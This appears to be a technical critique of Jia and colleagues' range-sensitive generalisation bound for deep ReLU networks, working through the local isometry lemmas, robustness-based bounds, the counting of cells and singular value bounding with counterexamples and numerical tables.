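Lemma 3.1 concerns a network without ReLUs, T = W_L · … · W₁, and inputs of length at most b. Each layer multiplies the length of a difference x − x′ by at most its σ_max. If each layer also multiplies it by at least its σ_min, then

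∏σ_min · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖Tx − Tx′‖ ≤ ∏σ_max · ‖x − x′‖

where ∏ stands for the product over all layers. Two inputs of length at most b are at most 2b apart, which gives

δ = 2b · max( |∏σ_max − 1|, |∏σ_min − 1| )

If each of five layers has singular values that range from 0.9 to 1.1, the largest values multiply to 1.61 and the smallest to 0.59. Then δ = 1.22b, which is 61% of the largest possible distance between two inputs. With 20 such layers, δ is about 11.5b.

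The lower inequality needs a condition because σ_min does not account for a layer's null space, the directions that the layer maps to zero. Jia and colleagues define the *variation subspace* of an input x as the span of the differences x′ − x over all inputs x′ of interest, and require it to lie in the complement of the null space of T.

The proof uses the *orthogonal complement* of the null space, which contains only vectors at right angles to every discarded direction. The literal complement contains every vector outside the null space, including some whose lengths the matrix does not preserve. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0 has one nonzero singular value, 1, but it maps (0.01, 1), which lies outside its null space, to (0.01, 0), about a hundredth of its length.

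Even with this correction, the condition concerns only the null space of the whole product, while the proof requires the difference to avoid the directions discarded by each layer in turn. The lower inequality still holds if every layer has full rank and the layer widths either never increase or never decrease through the network. Other linear networks can violate it, and so can ReLU networks with square layers, because a ReLU removes rows from the weight matrix.

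### Linear regions

Once we know which units are active, meaning that the ReLU does not set them to zero, we can write the whole network as a product of matrices. A *linear region* is a part of the input space on which the same units stay active. On a region q, Lemma 3.2 gives

T_q = W_L^q · … · W₁^q

where W_i^q is W_i with the rows of the inactive units set to zero.

The proof goes through the layers in order. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off at a hyperplane, which is a line when the input is two-dimensional. These hyperplanes cut the input space into pieces. Within a piece, the first layer's output is a linear function of the input, so the second layer's units also switch at flat boundaries and cut the piece further.

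One example is a network with two inputs and three layers. W₁ and W₃ are the identity, W₂ rotates the plane 80° clockwise, and a ReLU follows each of the first two layers. The first layer divides the plane into its four quadrants. The second layer divides only the quadrant where both inputs are positive, along the line x₂ = 5.67x₁, so the network has five linear regions.

Lemma 3.2 makes no assumption about the data. Jia and colleagues state it for networks without biases, but it also holds with biases, which shift the boundaries between regions and cancel when we subtract the outputs for two inputs in the same region. The lemma also covers max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each group of units. The later argument about distances requires groups that don't overlap, because overlapping groups can copy one unit's value into several outputs and so increase distances.

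### How far a region extends around a training example

Lemma 3.3 shows that a trained network is linear within a certain distance of every training example. Take the training example that lies closest to the boundary of its region, and the unit that switches at that boundary. Let z be the number that enters this unit's ReLU and l the unit's layer. Moving the input by a distance r within the region changes z by at most r · σ_max(W₁) · … · σ_max(W_l). The unit switches at z = 0, so the boundary is at least |z| divided by this product away. With o = 2|z|, the cell diameter is

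h = o / ( σ_max(W₁) · … · σ_max(W_l) )

For z = 0.3 and a product of 6, the boundary is at least 0.05 away, and h = 0.1. Larger spectral norms make the cells smaller. The value of o depends on the training data and the trained weights, and a single training image very near a boundary makes every cell tiny.

Two details of the proof need correcting. Jia and colleagues use the unit's output in place of z, but an inactive unit outputs zero, so the proof should use the value before the ReLU. They also prove linearity only within h/2 of a training example, while the lemma states it within h. A cell of diameter h can contain points up to h away from its training example, and some of these may lie in another region. Halving the cell diameter fixes this, but it multiplies the number of cells by 2^k when the data have k dimensions, which is about a thousand for k = 10.

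### From whole matrices to active rows

Within a cell that contains a training example, the network acts as the linear network T_q, whose layers keep only the active rows. Lemma 3.4 carries the value of δ over from the full weight matrices to these smaller ones. It relies on Cauchy's interlacing law, which *Random matrices* (2008) states for square matrices. If W′ is an n × n matrix W with k rows removed, and σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values in descending order, then

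σᵢ(W) ≥ σᵢ(W′) ≥ σᵢ₊ₖ(W)

Removing rows therefore never raises the largest singular value. If W has full rank, removing rows also never lowers the smallest one, because the smallest singular value of W′ is its (n − k)th and so is at least σₙ(W).

Jia and colleagues apply both conclusions to layers of every shape, but the one about σ_min does not hold for all of them. *Scalable Learning and MAP Inference for Nonsymmetric Determinantal Point Processes* (2020) restates a version for rectangular matrices. That version guarantees that removing a row will not lower the smallest singular value of a full-rank layer, but only if the layer has no more outputs than inputs. If the layer has more outputs than inputs, removing a row can only lower the smallest singular value or leave it unchanged, as long as at least as many rows as columns remain. This follows from a theorem that *Improved Analysis of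 the Accelerated Noisy Power Method* (2026) quotes from a textbook.

A ReLU layer can shrink distances even when all the singular values of its weight matrix are 1. For example, a layer with two inputs and three units could have a weight matrix with rows (0.1, 0), (−0.995, 0) and (0, 1). Both singular values are 1, up to rounding. When both inputs are positive, the ReLU switches off the second unit, and the remaining rows have singular values 1 and 0.1. The layer then shrinks distances along x₁ to a tenth.

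The lemma is also looser than necessary. It uses the factor 2b, the largest distance between any two inputs, although two inputs in the same cell are at most h apart. In the half of the lemma that bounds expansion, h can replace 2b. If b = 10 and h = 0.1, this makes the permitted expansion 200 times smaller.

### A network that preserves every singular value but not distance

In the three-layer network with the 80° rotation, every singular value is 1, so the formula gives δ = 0. Take two inputs with x₁ positive and x₂ negative that differ only in x₁:

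| Stage | First input | Second input | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, −1) | (1.1, −1) | 0.1 |
| After W₁ and ReLU | (1, 0) | (1.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| After W₂ | (0.174, −0.985) | (0.191, −1.083) | 0.1 |
| After ReLU | (0.174, 0) | (0.191, 0) | 0.017 |
| After W₃ | (0.174, 0) | (0.191, 0) | 0.017 |

The rotation preserves the distance but moves almost all of the difference into the second coordinate, which the next ReLU sets to zero. This leaves cos 80°, or about 17%, of the distance.

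The example meets the conditions of the appendices. The inputs are bounded, the outputs are not zero, and both points lie in the same linear region, close enough for Lemma 3.3 to apply. All layers are square with full rank, so by interlacing, deleting the inactive rows cannot lower the smallest nonzero singular value, and the nonzero singular values of the active rows are all 1. In this region, T_q multiplies x₁ by 0.174 and discards x₂. The difference between the inputs lies along x₁, at right angles to the discarded direction, so the assumption holds even on its stricter reading.

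The error is in the proof of Lemma 3.1. To show that a difference never enters a direction v that some layer discards, Jia and colleagues trace v back to the input with the pseudo-inverse W†, which undoes the earlier layers W as far as possible. They then assume that sending the result forward again restores v, so that WW†v = v. This is true only if the earlier layers can produce v. In the example, the active part of the second layer discards v = (0.985, −0.174), but only multiples of (1, 0) can occur after the first ReLU. WW†v is therefore (0.985, 0), which the second layer does not discard.

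When a ReLU switches off a unit, it removes that unit's row and makes the next layer's column for that unit irrelevant. Lemma 3.4 accounts only for the rows, which is another way to see the failure. Removing both a row and a column from the rotation matrix leaves the single entry 0.174.

In the opposite quadrant, where x₁ is negative and x₂ positive, the same network maps every input to (0.985x₂, 0.174x₂). Distances along x₂ stay exactly the same. The weights are the same in both quadrants, so no formula that contains only their singular values can give the correct contraction in both.

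If two inputs in a cell are at most h apart, the network can reduce the distance between them by at most h, so the contraction half always holds locally with δ = h. In the example, the reduction is up to 0.83h, but the formula gives zero.

### What each half needs

The expansion half holds without further assumptions, since it is only the Lipschitz bound in another form. For any two inputs of length at most b, in the same region or not,

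‖Tx − Tx′‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + 2b · |∏σ_max − 1|

This inequality holds without cells or interlacing. Overlapping max pooling would again be an exception. Jia and colleagues prove two generalisation bounds; the simpler one uses only this half, and the main one uses both halves.

For the contraction half, two further quantities matter in each layer. One is sᵢ, the smallest nonzero singular value of the active rows. The other is θᵢ, the angle between the incoming difference and the space of directions at right angles to everything that the active rows discard. Layer i keeps at least sᵢ · cos θᵢ of the length of the difference, so within a linear region

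‖Tx − Tx′‖ ≥ s₁cos θ₁ · … · s_L cos θ_L · ‖x − x′‖

In the example, every sᵢ is 1 and the only nonzero angle is 80°, which gives the observed 17%. Lemma 3.1 in effect sets every angle to zero, and Lemma 3.4 replaces sᵢ with the σ_min of the full matrix. Finding the true angles and sᵢ requires running the network on data to see which units are active. One could instead calculate the smallest nonzero singular value of T_q directly at each training example. This gives a correct lower bound for differences orthogonal to the null space of T_q, but the bound is not expressed in terms of the singular values of the individual weight matrices.

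Massucco and colleagues reach the same condition by studying gradients. They point out that even if each layer preserves lengths on some subspace, the network as a whole may not preserve them on any, because the subspaces have to line up from layer to layer. They trained 100-layer ReLU networks of width 64 on handwritten digits, starting from orthogonal weight matrices, whose singular values are all 1. With independently drawn matrices, test accuracy was 11.35%, about the same as always guessing one digit. When all layers started from a single orthogonal matrix, arranged so that each layer undid the rotation of the one before, accuracy was 97.2%. At a depth of five, the two versions differed by less than half a percentage point. The experiment tests how well networks train, not how well they generalise, but it shows how much can depend on alignment when the initial singular values are identical.

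Even in a single ReLU layer, contraction is harder to control than expansion. Freeman and Haider (2025), in *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval*, study layers that never map two different inputs to the same output. This requires the weight matrix rows active at each input to span the whole input space. They proved that the distance between two outputs of such a layer is at least about s/2 times the distance between the inputs, where s is the smallest singular value, over all inputs, of the matrix formed by the active rows. This bound can be improved by at most a factor of 2.

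This requirement conflicts with the interlacing argument, which protects σ_min only in layers with at most as many units as inputs. Without biases, the units active at x are inactive at −x, apart from any that are exactly zero. A layer with n inputs therefore needs at least 2n units for its active rows to span the space at both points, so no layer without biases can have both the protection and the guarantee for the whole input space. *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024) describes the corresponding question for several layers in sequence as central and leaves it open.

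### When the assumption is plausible for images

The contraction half can therefore hold only for restricted data, which is why Jia and colleagues introduce the variation subspace. They argue that differences that vanish in the network are trivial and of no practical interest, and that natural images lie on a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the images have pixels. The spectral-norm bounds depend on the data only through the lengths of the inputs and the margins. Their analysis also depends on how far the training images lie from the boundaries of their regions, how many directions images vary in, and whether the network keeps those directions.

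Suppose a network maps CIFAR-10 images, which consist of 3,072 numbers each, to 512 features. At any one image, the network discards at least 2,560 dimensions. If nearby images differ in only 20 ways, such as lighting, position and pose, their differences lie in a 20-dimensional subspace, and a typical subspace of that size meets the discarded one only at zero. The weaker form of the assumption, that no difference vanishes completely, is then plausible. It is false if the images contain independent noise in every pixel, because they then vary in all 3,072 directions.

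The stricter form, which the proof uses, is much less plausible because it requires all 20 directions to lie entirely within the 512 dimensions that the network keeps. A random direction has only about 41% of its length there (the square root of 512/3,072). The dimensions that a trained network keeps aren't random, but training doesn't require it to keep all variation either. For example, a classifier that ignores lighting should map two photographs of the same cat, one slightly brighter, to nearly the same output, which shrinks a difference that the assumption requires the network to preserve.

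The case for local isometry is stronger for differences that change the label, since a network that classifies well has to preserve them and contracting them does harm. However, the lemmas cover only pairs within one cell, and two images of different classes would have to be almost identical to share a small cell.

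## From local isometry to a bound on the generalisation gap

Local isometry limits how much a network changes the distance between two nearby inputs. Jia and colleagues turn this limit into a guarantee about new data using a theorem about *algorithmic robustness*, the property that a trained model has nearly the same loss on a training example and on any new example close to it.

### The robustness theorem

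Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divide the space of all labelled examples into K cells before anyone draws the training data. Suppose that the trained model's loss always lies between 0 and M, and that its loss on a training example differs by at most ε from its loss on anything else in the same cell. Then, with probability at least 1 − ν,

|expected loss − training loss| ≤ ε + M·√( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/ν)) / m )

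To prove the bound, we write the expected loss as a sum over cells, each contributing its probability times its average loss. We then replace each probability with the fraction of the m training examples in that cell, which changes the sum by at most M times the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities and the fractions. Within a cell, the average loss differs from the loss on each training example by at most ε, which gives the first term.

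The total difference is twice the largest amount by which the probability of any group of cells exceeds the share of training examples in that group. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single group has an excess of λ/2 or more with probability at most exp(−mλ²/2). K cells form 2^K groups, so the probability that any of them has such an excess is at most 2^K·exp(−mλ²/2). Setting this equal to ν and solving for λ gives the square root.

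This is the counting argument behind uniform convergence, applied to groups of cells instead of networks. The number of weights does not appear in the bound. With 100 cells, 50,000 examples, M = 1 and ν = 0.05, the square-root term is 5.4 percentage points. It reaches 100 points at about 36,000 cells, so the bound is useful only if there are fewer cells than training examples.

The term ε prevents the bound from being small for a model that only memorises. A lookup table that stores the training images and guesses on all others has loss 0 on every training example and loss 1 on most other points in the same cells. For this table ε = 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A network's weights affect the bound only through ε and through how small the cells must be to keep ε small.

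### Margins in the input space and the Jacobian

Xu and Mannor's simplest example is a classifier whose decision boundary stays at least a distance r from every training example. If the cells are smaller than r and each class has its own set of cells, the classifier gives every input in a cell the same label as that cell's training example, so ε is zero under the 0/1 loss.

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, calculate such a distance for a trained network from its *Jacobian* J(x), the matrix of the network's derivatives at the input x. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which score i changes as input coordinate j increases. By the chain rule, J(x) is the product of the Jacobians of the individual layers. For a ReLU network, J(x) is the matrix T_q of the linear region that contains x.

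If an input moves in a straight line from x to x′, the output changes by the average Jacobian along that line, multiplied by x′ − x. The network therefore stretches the distance by at most the largest spectral norm of J on the line. This norm can replace the Lipschitz constant in the distance over which a training example with margin γ keeps its label, so the decision boundary is at least

r = γ / (√2 · max ‖J‖)

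away, where the maximum is over inputs around the example. (Sokolić and colleagues put the √2 in the numerator, which makes r twice as large. This cannot be right for a network that simply returns its two inputs as scores. At the input (1, 0), the margin and the norm of the Jacobian are both 1, but the boundary is 0.71 away, not 1.41.)

It remains to count the cells. Sokolić and colleagues assume that the inputs lie on a k-dimensional manifold that (C/ρ)^k balls of radius ρ can cover, where C is a constant that depends on the manifold. With cells of diameter r and |Y| classes, the robustness theorem gives

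gap ≤ √( 2 ln 2 · |Y| · (2C/r)^k / m ) + √( 2 ln(1/ν) / m )

This requires every training example to have a correct label and to lie further than r from the boundary, so the example closest to the boundary determines how large r can be for all of them.

The maximum of ‖J‖ is never larger than the product of the layers' spectral norms. Sokolić and colleagues emphasise that this product is 1 at any depth if all weight matrices have orthonormal rows, and their bound then doesn't grow with depth or width. But doubling the Lipschitz constant halves r and multiplies their bound by 2^(k/2), which is 32 for k = 10, whereas the bound of Bartlett and colleagues only doubles when the product of spectral norms doubles.

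Because of the same steepness, using the Jacobian instead of the product of spectral norms tightens the bound considerably when layers partly cancel. For example, if two layers undo each other, and the product of their spectral norms is 4 while their Jacobian has norm 1, using the Jacobian makes the bound 1,024 times smaller at k = 10. However, the maximum Jacobian norm is hard to find because it has to cover a whole neighbourhood of each training example, and Sokolić and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute the margin that sets the size of this neighbourhood.

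### The bound from expansion alone

Jia and colleagues replace the condition on every margin with a loss that changes gradually. Let T be the map from inputs to scores, and let A be the most the loss can change per unit distance that the scores move. For the ramp loss, which falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to γ, A is √2/γ.

Take two examples with the same label in a cell of diameter h. By the expansion half of local isometry, their scores are at most h + δ′ apart, where δ′ = 2b·|∏σ_max − 1| and b is the greatest length of an input. Their losses therefore differ by at most A(h + δ′). This is the ε of the robustness theorem, and substituting it gives Theorem 3.1:

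gap ≤ A(h + δ′) + M·√( (2 ln 2 · |Y| · (2C/h)^k + 2 ln(1/ν)) / m )

Training examples may now lie close to the decision boundary or on the wrong side of it, but the first term is no longer zero.

### Several labels in one cell

The factor |Y| appears because the loss jumps when the label changes. If a network is confident that a photograph shows a cat, its loss on that photograph is near zero when the label is "cat" and large when the label is "dog". No Lipschitz constant covers this jump, so the bounds above need a separate copy of every cell for each class.

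Theorem 3.2, the main result of Jia and colleagues, has only one copy of each cell, for all labels. Pairs with the same label contribute A(h + δ) as before. For pairs with different labels, the paper defines the *pairwise error function*

PE(δ) = the largest |loss on (x, y) − loss on (x′, y′)| over all pairs with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ h and h − δ ≤ ‖Tx − Tx′‖ ≤ h + δ

The theorem then reads

gap ≤ max{ A(h + δ), PE(δ) } + M·√( (2 ln 2 · (2C/h)^k + 2 ln(1/ν)) / m )

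with δ = 2b·max( |∏σ_max − 1|, |∏σ_min − 1| ). This δ contains the smallest singular values, and it is the reason for calling the bound range-sensitive. If the network contracts the distance between a cat and a dog in the same cell, it may be unable to tell them apart. A larger δ permits more contraction, so more pairs count towards PE and its value can only rise.

Dropping the number of classes from the second term makes it about 3 times smaller for ten classes and 32 times smaller for 1,000. Jia and colleagues describe this improvement as incremental and think the theorem is valuable mainly because it shows that contraction matters. The definition of PE does not support that conclusion well.

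The lower limit, h − δ, is wrong because local isometry guarantees only that the outputs are at least ‖x − x′‖ − δ apart, and two inputs in a cell can be much closer together than h. When δ = 0, for example, PE includes only pairs whose outputs are exactly h apart. Replacing h with ‖x − x′‖ in both limits corrects this. But in either version, the lower limit excludes nothing when δ is at least h. For b = 1 and h = 0.01, the lower limit can exclude a pair only if ∏σ_max and ∏σ_min are both within 0.005 of 1.

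Even the corrected function does not help with the ramp loss. Suppose a cell contains a possible image of a dog and a training image of a cat whose margin is at least γ, so that the loss on the cat image is 0.

- If A(h + δ) is less than 1, the scores of the two images are less than γ/√2 apart, and the difference between the cat score and the dog score changes by less than γ from one image to the other. This difference is at least γ for the cat, so it is still positive for the dog. The network therefore misclassifies the dog, its loss there is 1, and PE = 1.
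- If A(h + δ) is 1 or more, the other half of the maximum already makes the bound vacuous.

A useful bound is therefore possible only if no well-fitted training example shares a cell with another class. If the classes are far enough apart that each cell contains only one class, the argument for Theorem 3.1 works without the factor |Y| and uses only the largest singular values.

### When the degree of isometry is zero

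Jia and colleagues next look for the weights that minimise δ. Lemma 3.5 states that δ = 0 only if the singular values within each layer are all equal and both products, ∏σ_max and ∏σ_min, are 1.

The proof is short. By its definition, δ is zero exactly when both products equal 1. In layer i, write σ_min = αᵢ·σ_max, where αᵢ is greater than 0 and at most 1. Then

1 = ∏σ_min = (α₁ · … · α_L) · ∏σ_max = α₁ · … · α_L

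Numbers that are at most 1 can have a product of 1 only if each of them is 1. So σ_min = σ_max in every layer.

Different layers can scale lengths by different factors, such as 2 in one layer and 0.5 in the next. Jia and colleagues choose the simplest solution, in which all singular values are 1 and every weight matrix has orthonormal rows or columns.

Minimising the lemma's formula doesn't always minimise the distortion. The three-layer network with an 80° rotation has δ = 0 by the formula, yet its ReLUs shrink some distances to 17% of their original length. The formula can also give too high a value, because δ′ contains the absolute value of ∏σ_max − 1. Five layers with spectral norms of 0.9 have a product of 0.59, which gives δ′ = 0.82b, although such a network cannot expand any distance. A product of 1 is therefore no better than a smaller one for limiting expansion, apart from the effect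 of smaller weights on the margins.

### How fast the number of cells grows

The second term of the bound depends mainly on (2C/h)^k. With C = 1, cells of diameter h = 0.1, m = 50,000 examples, M = 1 and ν = 0.05, it takes these values:

| Dimension of the data, k | Number of cells | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 17,000 |
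| 20 | 10^26 | 54 billion |

The loss never exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous even in four dimensions. At k = 10, reducing the second term to 1 would require either 14 trillion images or cells of diameter 0.7. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) had already noted that bounds based on robustness are generally not tight, because covering numbers can be large.

Larger weights make this worse, because doubling the product of spectral norms in Lemma 3.3 halves the permitted h and multiplies the number of cells by 2^k. For k = 10, this makes the second term 32 times as large.

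Jia and colleagues argue that spectral norms become extremely large when a network fits random labels, so the cells shrink and the bound becomes vacuous, while for ordinary CIFAR-10 the singular values may stay in a "benign range". The table casts doubt on the argument about ordinary CIFAR-10. Even with the cell diameter set to 0.1 regardless of the weights, the bound is useless unless the images vary in three directions or fewer.

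### The distance between two inputs in a cell

The first term is also much larger than necessary, because δ′ contains the factor 2b where the cell diameter h would suffice. With b = 1, ∏σ_max = 10 and h = 0.01, replacing 2b with h reduces δ′ from 18 in the printed formula to 0.09. For the ramp loss with γ = 1, this change reduces the first term from about 25 to 0.14.

This correction changes what the bound depends on. When ∏σ_max is at least 1, h + δ′ becomes h·∏σ_max, which is just the Lipschitz bound on the distance between the two outputs. The first term is then

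A · h · ∏σ_max

and this form is also valid when the product is below 1. The value 1 no longer has any special role.

Is the corrected bound informative? Take b = C = 1 and k = 10, and assume that the classes are far enough apart to drop the factor |Y|. A network without biases cannot produce scores of length greater than ∏σ_max, so no margin exceeds √2·∏σ_max. For any γ that at least one training example reaches, A·∏σ_max is therefore at least 1. In the most favourable case it equals 1, and with 50,000 examples the whole bound is about

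h + 0.17/h⁵

The minimum of this expression is 1.17, at h = 0.97, so the bound is vacuous even with the best possible weights and a free choice of h. With the best h, the bound falls only as m^(−1/(k+2)), so halving it at k = 10 takes 4,096 times as many examples.

### Cells that depend on the training sample

Xu and Mannor's robustness theorem requires K and the cells to be independent of the training set. In Theorem 3.2, the diameter h depends on the trained weights and on how close the training examples lie to the boundaries of their linear regions, neither of which is known before training. Jia and colleagues apply the robustness theorem directly, so their proof doesn't cover this dependence.

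A union bound over a grid of scales solves this problem. Before drawing the data, we fix one division of the input space for each diameter 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and assign the j-th division a failure probability of ν/(j(j + 1)). These probabilities add up to ν, so with probability at least 1 − ν the guarantee holds for all the divisions at once. After training, we use the largest of these diameters that the network permits. The positions of the cells don't matter, because the network is linear within a certain distance of each training example in every direction.

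At the tenth scale, the repair adds 4.7 to ln(1/ν), which is negligible beside K. Rounding h down loosens the bound more, because it can halve the diameter and so multiply the number of cells by up to 2^k. With steps of 10% instead of a factor of 2, the number of cells grows by at most 2.6 times for k = 10. Xu and Mannor prove a similar corollary that holds for every K at once, and they also give the reason that a classifier's margin is known only after training.

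The expansion half holds for any two inputs, so it does not restrict h. Only the contraction half requires small cells. For that half, Xu and Mannor's *pseudo-robustness* limits how much a few training images close to a boundary can loosen the bound, because it lets the condition on ε fail for some training examples. If M = 1, exempting 1% of them adds at most one percentage point to the bound.

### Counting only the occupied cells

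Most of the 10 trillion cells in the ten-dimensional example are empty, since 50,000 images can occupy at most 50,000 of them. Xu and Mannor conjectured that one could reduce the dependence on K and left this as an open problem. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, solved it by replacing K with the number K₀ of cells that contain at least one training example:

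expected loss ≤ training loss + ε + M·[ (1 + √2)·√( K₀ ln(2K/ν) / m ) + 2K₀ ln(2K/ν) / m ]

The total number of cells now enters the bound only through a logarithm. The proof bounds the total probability of the empty cells rather than estimating each one separately. This total is 1 minus the probability of the occupied cells, so it is enough to show that the occupied cells have nearly all the probability. An earlier result proved that the factor √K is unavoidable for the worst possible distribution of the data, but K₀ depends on the actual distribution. If the c
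ells' probabilities, in descending order, fall exponentially, K₀ grows only about as fast as ln m.

Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that their theorem directly improves the bound of Sokolić and colleagues, and the same substitution works in the bound of Jia and colleagues. In the ten-dimensional example, the second term falls from 17,000 to about 81, even if every image has a cell to itself. It would fall below 1 only if the 50,000 images shared about 158 cells.

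On seven image datasets with pixel values from 0 to 1, K₀ was extremely small compared with K when the cells were cubes with a side of 0.1. But K₀ can never exceed m, while K is 10^784 for the 784-pixel MNIST digits, so it is more important to compare K₀ with m. Two images share a cube only if no pixel differs by more than a tenth of its range, which is rare for different images. If each of the 60,000 training digits occupies its own cube, the terms after ε add up to about 3,700. The original theorem gives about 10^390, so the new bound is far smaller, but both are vacuous.

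Coarser cells lower K₀ but can raise ε. Kawaguchi and colleagues also projected the images onto a few random directions and divided the projected space into 100 cells, of which the training images occupied fewer than 30. With 30 occupied cells and 60,000 examples, the new terms come to 16 percentage points. The original theorem gives 5 points for 100 cells, so the original bound is tighter here unless the true K₀ was far below 30. Two images with the same projection can also look completely different, so the loss could vary by as much as M within a cell.

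### A bound that leaves out robustness

Later work tried to make such bounds computable. In *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, Than, Phan and Vu (2024) note that a model can generalise well even if the algorithm that trained it is not robust, and base their bound on the local robustness of the trained model. But that robustness depends on the loss at inputs outside the training set, so the training data alone cannot determine it.

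Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, replace the robustness term with one that depends only on how the data are spread over the cells. In its computable form, the bound is the training error plus a quantity calculated from K, the number of examples in each cell and the chosen confidence. They applied it to 30 networks trained on the 1.28 million ImageNet images, with 200 cells and 95% confidence. These are the results for three of the networks, with cells around random centres in the input space:

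| Network | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 V1 | 13.1% | 23.9% | 49.8% |
| ConvNext Large | 3.8% | 15.6% | 40.5% |
| ViT L 16 V1 | 3.5% | 20.3% | 40.1% |

All 30 bounds were below 100%. With cells built by clustering ImageNet's validation images, the bound for the last network fell to 30.0%.

In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) call these guarantees vacuous. They computed bounds of 86.55% for a small convolutional network on MNIST and 90.58% for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Random guessing among ten classes has an error of 90%. They add that the bound can't distinguish an easy problem from a harder one, and that they had to compute the cells from held-out data to get even these results.

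The size of the datasets explains most of the disagreement. For 200 cells holding equal numbers of images, Than and Phan's formula adds about 26 percentage points with ImageNet's 1.28 million images, but about 98 with 50,000. On these numbers alone, the bound is informative for ImageNet but nearly useless for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Than and Phan acknowledge that it is vacuous for samples of up to roughly 10,000 examples.

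More seriously, the theorem appears to be false. The bound exceeds the training error by 36.65 points for every network in the table and for the other 27. The added quantity does not depend on the network, so it would be the same for a network that had memorised its training set.

The Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels is nearly such a case, with a training error of 4.8%. Changing the labels doesn't move any image to a different cell, so the bound would be about 41.5%. No network can predict random labels better than chance, so with 1,000 classes the true error is 99.9%. The bound would therefore fail in every training run, although a guarantee with 95% confidence may fail in only one run out of twenty.

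The error is in the step that replaces the robustness term. The proof conditions on the trained network and then treats the training examples in each cell as independent draws from that cell. This is correct for a network fixed in advance, but not for one trained on those examples, because they are no longer typical of their cells. A memorising network, for instance, is right on them and wrong almost everywhere else. In Xu and Mannor's theorem, ε bounds the difference in loss between a training example and other points in its cell, and for a memorising network it is 1.

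Than and Phan also report a correlation of 0.986 across six networks between test error and one component of their more general bound, the error in each cell weighted by the square root of the cell's share of the data. They calculated this component from ImageNet's validation images, so it is a weighted average of errors on held-out data, and a high correlation is unsurprising. Those 50,000 labelled images provide a much tighter guarantee without any cells. If a network played no part in choosing the images, then by Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, its true error is at most 0.55 percentage points above its error on them.

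## Training with singular values held near one

The formula for δ in the bound of Jia and colleagues gives zero when every singular value of every weight matrix is 1, and they recommend keeping the singular values close to 1 during training. *Improving training of deep neural networks via Singular Value Bounding* (Jia, 2016) had already proposed this method to make deep networks easier to train, without giving a generalisation bound. If the method lowers test error, the reason could therefore be a smaller generalisation gap or better optimisation.

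### Clipping, exact orthogonality and soft penalties

*Singular Value Bounding* starts from weight matrices with orthonormal rows or columns, which have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. All singular values are then 1. Ordinary gradient descent moves them away from 1, so about once per epoch (a pass through the training data) the algorithm computes the decomposition W = UΣVᵀ for each layer. It moves any singular value outside the band

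1/(1 + ε) ≤ σ ≤ 1 + ε

to the nearer end of the band, multiplies the three matrices together again and resumes training. For example, the matrix with rows (1.2, 1.6) and (0.4, −0.3) has singular values 2 and 0.5. With ε = 0.05, clipping changes them to 1.05 and 0.95, and the rows become (0.63, 0.84) and (0.76, −0.57). The principal directions stay the same.

Keeping the weights exactly orthogonal takes more computation than clipping their singular values. The matrices with orthonormal columns form a curved surface called the *Stiefel manifold*. At every step, the exact method removes the part of the gradient that points off this surface, updates the weights and then uses a matrix factorisation to return them to the surface. Jia and colleagues argue that better solutions may lie slightly off the surface, where clipping can still reach them.

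A soft penalty instead adds λ·‖WᵀW − I‖_F² to the training loss for each layer. Up to a constant, this is λ times the sum of (σ² − 1)² over the layer's singular values. It penalises stretching much more than shrinking. A singular value of 2 contributes 9 to the sum and one of 0.5 contributes only 0.56, although clipping treats the two as equally far from 1. The penalty's gradient is zero at σ = 0, so the penalty cannot restore a direction that a layer has collapsed completely.

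Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, penalise the spectral norm of WᵀW − I, which is the largest value of |σ² − 1|. They call this penalty SRIP, for "spectral restricted isometry property". When W has more columns than rows, WᵀW − I always has an eigenvalue of −1, so the penalty stays at exactly 1 as long as no singular value exceeds √2, and it fails to discourage small singular values. Bansal and colleagues also try adding ‖WWᵀ − I‖_F² to the ordinary soft penalty to handle matrices of both shapes, but the two terms differ only by a constant, so this just doubles λ.

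### Why batch normalisation undoes the constraint

*Batch normalisation* divides each unit's output by its standard deviation φ over the data and multiplies it by a trainable number υ. It also shifts the output, which doesn't affect distances. Both numbers are fixed after training, so the layer in effect multiplies its input by GW instead of W, where G is a diagonal matrix with entries υᵢ/φᵢ.

Jia and colleagues proved that if the singular values of W are all 1, those of GW lie between the smallest and largest |υᵢ/φᵢ|. If W has orthonormal rows, the singular values of GW are exactly the ratios |υᵢ/φᵢ|. For example, a layer with two units and ratios of 3 and 0.2 has singular values 3 and 0.2, even if training keeps W exactly orthogonal.

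Their remedy for clipped networks is *bounded batch normalisation*, which computes the average α of the ratios in a layer and clips each ratio to within a factor of 1 + ε̃ of α, where ε̃ is another small constant. For exactly orthogonal networks, *degenerate batch normalisation* leaves all units in a layer with the same ratio at the end of training.

Both methods keep the singular values within a layer close together, but neither limits their common scale. If α were 1.5 in each of 20 layers, the product of the spectral norms would be about 3,300 even with exactly orthogonal weights. δ = 0 requires ∏σ_max and ∏σ_min to equal 1, and the training does not enforce this.

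For convolutional layers, Jia and colleagues clip the singular values of a matrix that has one row of weights per filter, which they acknowledge is not the layer's actual linear map. For example, if a layer has a single 3 × 3 filter whose nine weights are all 1/3, the matrix is one row of length 1, so its only singular value is 1, but the filter multiplies a uniform image by 3 everywhere except at the edges.

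### The experiments of 2019

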